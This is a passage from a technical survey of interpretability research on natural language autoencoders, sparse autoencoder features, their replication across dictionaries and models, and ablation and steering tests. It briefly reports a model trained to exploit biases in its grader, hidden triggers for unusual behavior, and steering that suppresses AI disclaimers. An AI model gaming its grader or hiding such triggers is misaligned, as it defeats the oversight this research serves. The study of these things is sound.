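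However, this result doesn't set a limit on novel concepts. Some of the 20% to 40% of the variance that is missing may be lost because the descriptions are short and the reconstructor is imperfect, rather than because it has no translation. The recovered part may also contain concepts that the description never mentions. Suppose a description says that the text is nearing the end of a warranty clause. The reconstructor began as a copy of the model, so it may reproduce whatever the model usually represents at such a point, including a distinction that nobody has a word for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* similarly argues that successful reconstruction shows that a description carries enough information, but not that it explains what the activation does.

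The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighboring tokens. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

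*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction error is a weak check on individual claims in a description. A score based on this error picked the activation that matched a description out of 40 candidates in 95% of cases. But changing one claim in a description to something false increased the error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for using the description of a different activation.

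The false claim barely raised the error because it moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to the error that was already there. If the existing error has length 40 and a step at right angles to it has length 2, the new error is $\sqrt{40^2+2^2}\approx 40.05$. Training therefore does little to remove a false detail, and researchers can't rely on a low error to show that a particular claim is true.

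Newer methods try to reduce false claims in descriptions of activations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward a description for predicting the whole range of activations compatible with it instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of false claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use activations from several layers and tokens at once and also report fewer false claims. They found that long training can make descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks even when reconstruction improves.

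Natural language autoencoders describe an activation as a whole, so they can't directly label one dictionary feature. But a researcher could run an autoencoder on many tokens where an unreadable feature is active, and on similar tokens where it isn't, then look for claims that appear mainly in the descriptions of the first group. These claims would give the explainer new ideas about the feature, which other tests could then check.

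Natural language autoencoders can also find familiar concepts that a dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. The dictionary had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but investigations that used it didn't find a feature for the idea behind these habits. The natural language autoencoder often described that idea directly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, it may be unable to report a hidden trigger for unusual behavior, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

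### When many features share one description

A feature may also go unaudited because its description is accurate, though incomplete. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, for which human experts had used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other.

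McCann measures how much uncertainty about a feature's identity remains after reading its label. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, the uncertainty in bits is:

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

A label used only once adds 0 bits. "Plural nouns" adds $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101 \approx 0.93$ bits, about a third of the 2.85-bit total. That total is equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely features.

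Some of this overlap is harmless. The 101 features come from 18 places in the two models, and we expect a model to represent plural nouns in more than one layer. The collection also has unusually many grammar features, so other subjects may have fewer shared labels. But the experts noted differences between the features. Some respond to plural nouns in algebra, and others to plural nouns in scientific writing or code. One expert wasn't sure whether a pattern was real.

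Ordinary scores don't reveal these differences, because "plural nouns" may predict each feature's activity quite well. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. The test compares each feature with others that are active on similar texts. It measures how well the description distinguishes texts that activate only the first feature from texts that activate only one of the others. A description that fits both equally well scores about 0.5.

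Another proposal, which requires less computation, divides the usual score by the number of features with the same description. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, which seems too harsh, since two features in different layers may deserve the same description. The discrimination score is more useful for finding novel concepts because it helps identify what a familiar label leaves out. If two "plural nouns" features are active on different texts, the difference might be an arbitrary split, a familiar distinction such as algebra versus code, or something people have no word for.

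Better explainers are less likely to give similar descriptions to features with very different directions. He et al. tested this on 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B and found that it happened at a rate of 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% with their own. So at least some similar descriptions result from explainers being too general.

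### When one description lists several triggers

The reverse problem is a feature with several unrelated triggers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. If half of its activity comes from each, two possible descriptions would get these scores in ideal conditions:

| Description | Accuracy on random tokens | Balanced accuracy | Generative accuracy |
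|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | Over 0.999 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The incomplete description looks almost perfect on random tokens because the feature is nearly always off. Generative accuracy doesn't reveal the omission either, since every sentence about Socrates activates the feature. He and colleagues' training reward has a similar weakness because it depends on the highest activation among the texts written from a description. Naming one reliable trigger can therefore be enough for a high reward.

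Balanced accuracy reveals the omission, but it gives the complete list a perfect score. The list correctly describes when the feature is active, even though the feature doesn't represent a single concept. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a dictionary failure.

A description that scores well doesn't rule out a novel concept. Suppose a feature marks some unfamiliar turning point in contracts, folk tales and bug reports. An explainer could compile a long list of phrases that accompany it in each kind of text. The list might score well on new texts of the same kinds without anyone having understood the feature. To detect this, a researcher could test the feature on kinds of text that weren't used to make the list, such as sermons or recipes. If the feature is active at consistent points there, it follows a rule that the list doesn't capture.

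Some of the descriptions from SAGE look like precise lists of words with no explanation of why the words belong together. For one feature, SAGE lists "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but excludes "hamster", "Amsterdam" and "hamstrings". The listed words share some letters, so the cause may be a spelling pattern with exceptions, as in feature absorption.

### Are the most active features harder to describe?

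Unreadable features would matter less if they accounted for only a small share of a dictionary's activation. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 dictionaries and ranked the features in each by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation. They then gave a language model a feature's description and three passages, on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

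The model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small but statistically significant overall. Across the seven dictionary designs, the largest gap was 5.9 points, and two designs showed no significant difference. Zhang and Wang say that dominant features contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures a feature's share of the dictionary's activity, which doesn't show that the model relies on the feature.

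The dictionary alone could explain why dominant features are somewhat harder to describe. Zhang and Wang also trained 210 dictionaries on synthetic data, where the true concepts were known and no explainer was involved. The dominant features were again less likely to be active within a single concept. Novel concepts can't have caused that result, so there is little reason to use them to explain a two-point gap in language models.

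Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, other features with almost the same direction. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, for example, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. An explainer given only the activating passages would describe them as two different grammatical features and miss the similarity in their directions and effects.

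## Whether a feature reappears across seeds, sizes, data and models

Experts and explainers can judge only whether a feature makes sense to them, but researchers can check whether it reappears in a second dictionary without understanding what it represents.

### What counts as a match

Two dictionaries list their features in different orders, so researchers match features by direction. They usually count two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.14, so chance matches are not a problem. The threshold is still fairly loose. In the "sta" and "state" example, the "state" feature produced by absorption has a cosine of 0.71 with both original directions, so it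 would count as a match for either.

A feature's reappearance rate is the share of $N$ other dictionaries that contain a match for it:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(v_i, v_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $v_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other dictionary, and the term in braces is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the closest features to a "passenger ferries" feature in four other dictionaries have cosines of 0.93, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.52. Three of the four match, so the rate is 0.75.

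Some studies also compare encoder directions, the rows of $W$ that determine when each feature is active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, which can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries. Suppose the best matches for three features have decoder cosines of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.40, and encoder cosines of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.35. The average best decoder cosine is 0.69. Two of the three features have a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only one has both cosines above 0.7.

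### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one-to-one between dictionaries to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% between dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

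Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared features were also easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A feature can therefore follow a pattern that people recognize even if it is missing from a second run.

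Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Absorption is more common when fewer features are active, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause of the differences between seeds. They attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve), since each seed may lead training to a different one. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

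They also warn about Gemma Scope, a popular set of public dictionaries. Its developers at Google DeepMind told them that every dictionary in the set started from the same seed, so agreement between two of these dictionaries could be partly due to the shared seed.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Comparing two dictionaries shows whether a feature reappears, but estimating how often it reappears takes more dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated this rate for each feature by training 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

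This result is much better than the 30% for Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and a match required only similar decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly identical matches when they tried one-to-one pairing, so pairing doesn't explain the difference.

The design of the dictionary also made a large difference:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
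|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

All of these dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so whether a feature reappears depends partly on the training method. A researcher can make features reappear more often by choosing a design that reconstructs the activations less well. More training helped the main TopK design, but about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

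Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether unstable features matter to the model. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. By these averages, the unstable features removed had about 1.6 times as many activations in total as the stable ones, but removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

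This is good evidence that unstable features contribute little on average. It is weaker evidence about any one of them, because the test removed random groups, and a few important features could have been hidden among many trivial ones. The test also didn't match stable and unstable features by activation strength, and stable features more often activate very strongly.

Most unstable features also don't look like candidates for novel concepts. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy from the description alone. The activation records also show that many unstable features respond to punctuation, formatting or fragments of words, which suggests that the explainer doesn't mention spelling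 only because it found nothing better.

### Different features in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even when the second dictionary represents the same information. Suppose one dictionary has three features at right angles, with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another has these three:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

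The features in the second dictionary are also at right angles to each other and have length 1. The highest cosine between a feature in the first dictionary and one in the second is 0.67, so none of them match. But both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, so mixtures of either set can produce every direction in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of the others. A simple classifier could identify unstable features from their directions, and it worked about as well on a dictionary it had not seen. So unstable features tend to occupy the same part of the activation space in every run, though their individual directions change.

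Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. Dictionaries found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but found those in the plane only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make real features unstable, though, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause.

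Researchers may therefore need to test whether a subspace replicates, instead of a single feature. If an unreadable feature is missing from a second dictionary, a researcher could look there for a small group of features that together reproduce its direction and are active in the same places. *PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. Individual features varied between dictionary seeds, but the measured localization of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

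However, the shared region in GPT-2 is far too large to be a concept. The unstable features fill roughly 59–65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 of 768. A random subspace of that size would contain around 60% of the squared length of any direction, so finding that an unreadable feature lies mostly inside the region would be little evidence that the feature is real. Researchers need to find much smaller groups within the region and compare them with random groups of the same size.

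### A theory of atomic features

If dictionaries vary so much, it may seem that a model has no true set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this doesn't follow. They start by assuming that a model's representation of a text $x$ is a sum of a few basic features, which they call atoms:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

$A$ contains the directions of $M$ atoms, and $z(x)$ gives their strengths, with at most $K$ atoms active on any text. The directions must satisfy $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$, with a fixed $\gamma > 0$, for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. The difference between two combinations of $K$ atoms has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so this condition ensures that different combinations produce different activations.

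The uniqueness theorem also assumes richness, which means that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together somewhere, in freely varying proportions. Then no dictionary can reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time. Any dictionary that reproduces them exactly with the same $M$ and $K$ must contain the same atoms, and one with fewer features in total would need at least $2K$ at a time for some texts. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that contain redundant features.

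This is compatible with Dorrell's result that, in the extreme, the best dictionary has one feature per token, because that result applies to a finite set of tokens. Richness implies an infinite variety of mixtures, which no finite list of one-token features can cover.

Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every atom, and they only approximate the activations. For these, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a recovery principle. If $p_i$ is the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and atoms are numbered from most to least common, a dictionary with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ when:

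$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most frequent, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The principle assumes that the dictionary uses the right $K$ and that training reaches a loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that atoms vary in strength and that no atom occurs only alongside another.

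The guarantee covers few atoms. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth atom is 100 times rarer than the first. The sum is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, and with $C = 1$ the principle guarantees the $\sqrt{m}$ most common atoms. That is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 features and 362 for one of 131,072. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than guaranteed. The proofs were checked with the proof assistant Lean, so any doubt about the theory concerns its assumptions.

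The theory predicts that common features will persist as dictionaries grow, and that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of the feature directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes.

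For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, including some built from Wikipedia and some not. Any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and ignores sparsity. Its directions matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%. This suggests that similarity between the collections alone doesn't explain the overlap. A randomized copy of each embedding model would have checked more directly for features that come from the text.

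### Why larger dictionaries seem to disagree

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reached a different conclusion. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added feature improved the reconstruction, it supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary half its size.

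This part of their evidence is compatible with the atomic theory, which also predicts that larger dictionaries will find new features. The studies also measure different shares. If a dictionary grows from 1,000 to 2,000 features and keeps 700 of the original ones, 70% of the smaller dictionary has persisted, although 65% of the larger one is new.

The main disagreement is about whether features can be divided further. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into pieces for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the pieces are meaningful,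 though they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

This does not necessarily mean the Einstein feature is an artifact, because a model could use a separate unit for Einstein and still place it near the directions for science and German. The decomposition describes how directions are arranged, but showing which of them the model computes with would require an intervention.

Leask and colleagues say that sparsity causes features to merge. With three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two at a time. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", and only one at a time. This example violates richness, since red and blue never occur together and color and shape always have the same relative strength. If blue could be strong while square was weak, a single "blue square" direction would no longer be enough.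 Whether real models resemble this example or have atoms that vary freely is an important open question.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also think that too strict a limit on active features makes dictionaries merge atoms. They raised the limit from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. In the dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44 while dictionary size increased 128-fold. A result from the Gemini dictionaries supports this explanation. The feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of "ab" words in the dictionary with 512 features, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072. The drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones.

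But sparsity doesn't resolve the question. In both seed studies, allowing more active features made TopK features less reproducible. The models also differ. An embedding model summarizes a whole text, so topics may account for most of its features, while GPT-2's activations at each token must also support grammar, position and next-word prediction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing their theory on such activations next. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary dictionary size and sparsity independently on the same language model.

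The "a" feature also shows why a match in direction isn't enough. In the dictionary with 2,048 features, its direction still had a cosine of about 0.9 with the corresponding direction in the largest dictionary, so it would count as persistent. But it had stopped responding to three quarters of "ab" words. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared activations instead of directions, the share of persistent Gemini features fell from 73% to 60%.

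### The amount of training data

A feature may also fail to reappear because the second dictionary had too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. These were the results for Gemma 2 2B:

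| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. With 25 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference dictionary's. Description scores and several other measures didn't improve consistently with more data. A dictionary can therefore look fully trained by the usual measures while most of its features are still changing.

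Many features had a recognizable partner long before they had a close match. At 5 million tokens, matching BatchTopK features by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner 67% of the time, though only 2% of features met the strict standard. Such partners may have little in common. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small dictionary responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

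Even these figures may overstate how well features replicate. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the two features have the same position in their dictionaries, such as number 2,782. This would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different seeds, so the runs probably shared one. Without a second reference dictionary from a new seed, we also can't tell how much of the remaining gap more data would close.

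Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features should eventually agree as data increases, if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The seed studies give reasons to doubt both conditions, so more data may not be enough to make the features agree.

### Other models and other methods

Directions in different models aren't comparable, because each model has its own activation space. Researchers can instead run two models on the same texts and check whether a feature from each is active on the same ones. Between their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found about 11,000 pairs of features (about 8% of each dictionary) whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 pairs (about 21%) with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features include features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs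 and comments in source code.

A match between models is stronger evidence than a match between seeds, since an accident in one model's weights is unlikely to appear in another. But a missing match between models is weaker evidence against a feature, because the second model may not have the concept, especially if it is less capable. Two models trained on human writing are also most likely to share the concepts that are obvious in that writing, so keeping only shared features could remove novel concepts first. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work finding that features span similar spaces across language models, so between models too, a group of features may be easier to replicate than a single one.

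Dictionary features can also be compared with neurons. A neuron's position and direction are part of the model, so researchers who study the same model find the same neurons without training a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the feedforward parts of language models are as sparse a basis as dictionary features. If an unreadable feature closely matched a neuron in direction and activity, it would be unlikely to be an artifact of the dictionary's training.

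Cammarata's audits suggest that many neurons may be usable for this purpose. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron sides seemed to have one main job, about 7% handled two related tasks and 2–4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a similar audit of GPT-2 XL found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The model had not changed since then, so the improvement came from a new reading and better tools. Explainer failures may therefore account for many of the neurons that once seemed unreadable.

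That conclusion depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The connection makes sense once someone points it out, but a generous enough reader could connect almost anything this way. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings. thezvi adds that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

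Other methods look for groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that features built from neurons that are active together steer models better than sparse autoencoder features do. This makes them useful for comparison, but two methods can both work well without finding the same features. An unreadable feature gains support only if the other method also finds it, or finds a small group equivalent to it.

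### Artifacts that recur and concepts that don't

Artifacts of the loss, such as an "sta" feature that doesn't fire on "state", can recur in every run, and a rough calculation suggests that this could be common. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, experts found no coherent pattern in about 45% of the features of a Gemma dictionary. Suppose the same were true of the GPT-2 dictionaries, where on average only 25% of features failed to reappear. Even if all the features that failed to reappear were ones without a coherent pattern, at least 44% of the features without a pattern would still reappear. In the worked example with invented numbers, only 20% of dictionary failures passed the combined replication and intervention test. If 44% of them reappeared, the intervention test would have to reject more than half of those to bring the pass rate down to 20%.

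Few of the random GPT-2's features were stable, so text and network structure alone don't seem to produce many recurring features. Recurring artifacts in a trained model are therefore more likely to be distorted versions of something the model represents. Changing the dictionary's size, sparsity or design may expose these artifacts when changing the seed does not. The "a" feature, for example, changed greatly between dictionaries of 512 and 2,048 features for the same model.

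Real concepts can also fail to recur, particularly if they are rare. Suppose training finds a concept in only 3% of runs. A researcher who finds it and then trains one more dictionary has a 97% chance of not seeing it again. With 95 more dictionaries, it would reappear about three times on average and would usually count as unstable. The recovery principle doesn't cover this case because it guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms.

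It does suggest a better test, which is to train the second dictionary on more of the texts where the candidate feature is active. If the feature is a real atom, making it more common should make it easier to recover. The added texts could also create a feature for some quirk they share, so the test needs a randomized copy of the model as a control and new texts from different sources.

Stable features tend to have better descriptions, so a stable but unreadable feature is a reasonable place to look for a novel concept. But its stability doesn't show whether people already have the concept. One feature shared by Gemini and Nemotron responds to species of milkvetch, a plant that botanists have studied in detail but many readers won't know. How closely the two models' activations agree doesn't depend on whether the person examining them has heard of the plant.

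## Whether changing a feature changes behavior

A feature can reappear in every dictionary and still not affect what the model writes, because a network may compute things it never uses. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change it while the model is running and compare the result with what the model would otherwise have written.

### Removing a feature or adding to it

In ablation, researchers subtract the feature's contribution from the activations $x$ and let the model continue from the result:

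$$x' = x - h_i v_i$$

In steering, they add the feature's direction with a strength $\alpha$ that they choose:

$$x' = x + \alpha v_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature's activation and $v_i$ is its direction. Suppose the "passenger ferries" feature has an activation of 8 on the word "ferry". Ablation subtracts 8 times the direction at that word and changes nothing at words where the feature is off. Steering with a strength of 8 typically adds 8 times the direction at every word, even in text unrelated to ferries. So ablation tests how the model uses the feature where it naturally occurs, while steering tests what behavior adding the direction can cause. A related method, clamping, sets the feature's activation to a fixed value, and clamping it to zero is the same as ablation.

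A feature's activation is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that, in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the effect of ablating a feature correlated much less with its activation than with an estimate of its influence on the output.

### Features that track the input but have no effect

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before the expressions it applies to, so "+ 3" still needs one more expression. The models followed the rules more than 99% of the time.

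A dictionary for the arithmetic model contained a feature that was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. This looks like part of a counter, which the model would seem to need to write valid sequences. Menon and colleagues clamped the feature to its highest observed value, to zero and to the negative of the highest value. In the four unfinished sequences they report, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model supplied the right number at every setting. Clamping a feature for adjectives in the English model to a range of values also had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical.

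The model may store its count in several places, so that changing one copy has no effect, or it may compute this signal without using it. In either case, the feature had a clear description and would have scored well on interpretability, but the description was not reliable evidence of the feature's role in the model. Changing a feature that is hard to interpret could also have no effect.

Menon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a term to the dictionary's training loss. They take two tokens from the same text with similar feature activations, $l_1$ and $l_2$, and compare the output for a blend of the two with a blend of the two outputs:

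$$L_{\text{causal}} = \big\lVert\, g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2) - \left[\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\right] \big\rVert^2$$

The function $g$ runs the rest of the model, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is small when a gradual change in the features produces a matching gradual change in the output. With this loss, strengthening the adjective feature made nouns more likely to follow, as the grammar requires. However, many more sentences became ungrammatical once the effect was large.

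The new loss has its own bias, toward features whose effect on the output is the same in every context. It produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors are the same everywhere, but not for nouns, whose successors depend on their role in the sentence. It also found nothing in the arithmetic and bracket languages. A dictionary trained with this loss would probably miss a novel concept whose effect depended on context.

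### What to compare a change with

In large language models, the more common problem is that behavior changes too easily, so an effect is evidence about a feature only if other large changes to the model's activations don't also produce it.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering directions for behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal. Each direction was the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behavior and answers that showed the opposite. These directions changed behavior much more than any of the three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions calculated after shuffling the labels, and directions that disturbed the model's unrelated predictions by the same amount. The steering directions were not dictionary features, but the same controls would work for dictionary features.

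Raj also measured whether the changes harmed other abilities. For each behavior, Raj chose the strongest setting that seemed to lower scores by no more than 1 percentage point on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning, then tried it on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Even these settings could harm abilities that the three tests didn't cover.

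Pushing a model's activations in a random direction can also damage its output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that large random pushes reduced the variety of words Qwen3-1.7B used by about a third. They therefore compared the kind of damage as well as whether any occurred. They tested three features, labelled as philosophy of mind, wonder, and disclaimers about being an AI. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact, but suppressing all three reduced the recipes to sentence skeletons with placeholders in place of content. A detector flagged such text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions with a similar overall effect on the size and direction of the activations.

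This result also makes a lack of effect harder to interpret. A researcher who ablated only one of the three features would have concluded that it had nothing to do with recipes, because the other two compensated. Before dismissing an unreadable feature as inert, researchers should try ablating it together with features that are active in the same places.

The effect also depends on how strongly the feature is changed, so researchers should test a range of strengths and plot a dose-response curve. Normally, 87.5% of Qwen's answers to questions about its identity included a disclaimer about being an AI. Strengthening the "disclaimer" feature should have raised that figure, but at a strength of 1,000 it fell to zero. At 500, about a third of the average length of the activations, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, though only a minority of these answers were fully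 coherent. The shift was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where the disclaimer gave way to a voice that speaks as "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on the strongest examples may describe only one part of a feature's range.

Such switches may be rare or hard to observe. A search through Qwen's 50 top-ranked features found no other coherent one, because the text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its voice. The usual checks for broken text, which test for loops and very short answers, didn't detect this, even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

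Ronge and colleagues saw similar oddities when steering Llama 3.1 8B. When they slightly strengthened a feature for tennis, the model's favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only when they doubled the strength. Strengthening a feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and by 8 its grammar was getting worse. A researcher who tried only one strength could easily have misread either feature.

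The changed activations should also be ones that text could plausibly produce. A dictionary feature can't have a negative activation, so clamping it below zero creates a state that no text would produce. Pushing it by several times its highest natural activation does the same. A gentler test would swap only that feature's activation between two similar passages, one with the feature active and one without. If the outputs move toward each other, the model probably uses the difference in ordinary text.

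### Why triggers and effects can differ

Most descriptions are based on a feature's triggers, the texts on which it is active. Triggers depend on the encoder, but ablation and steering act along the feature's decoder direction, and their effects depend on later layers.

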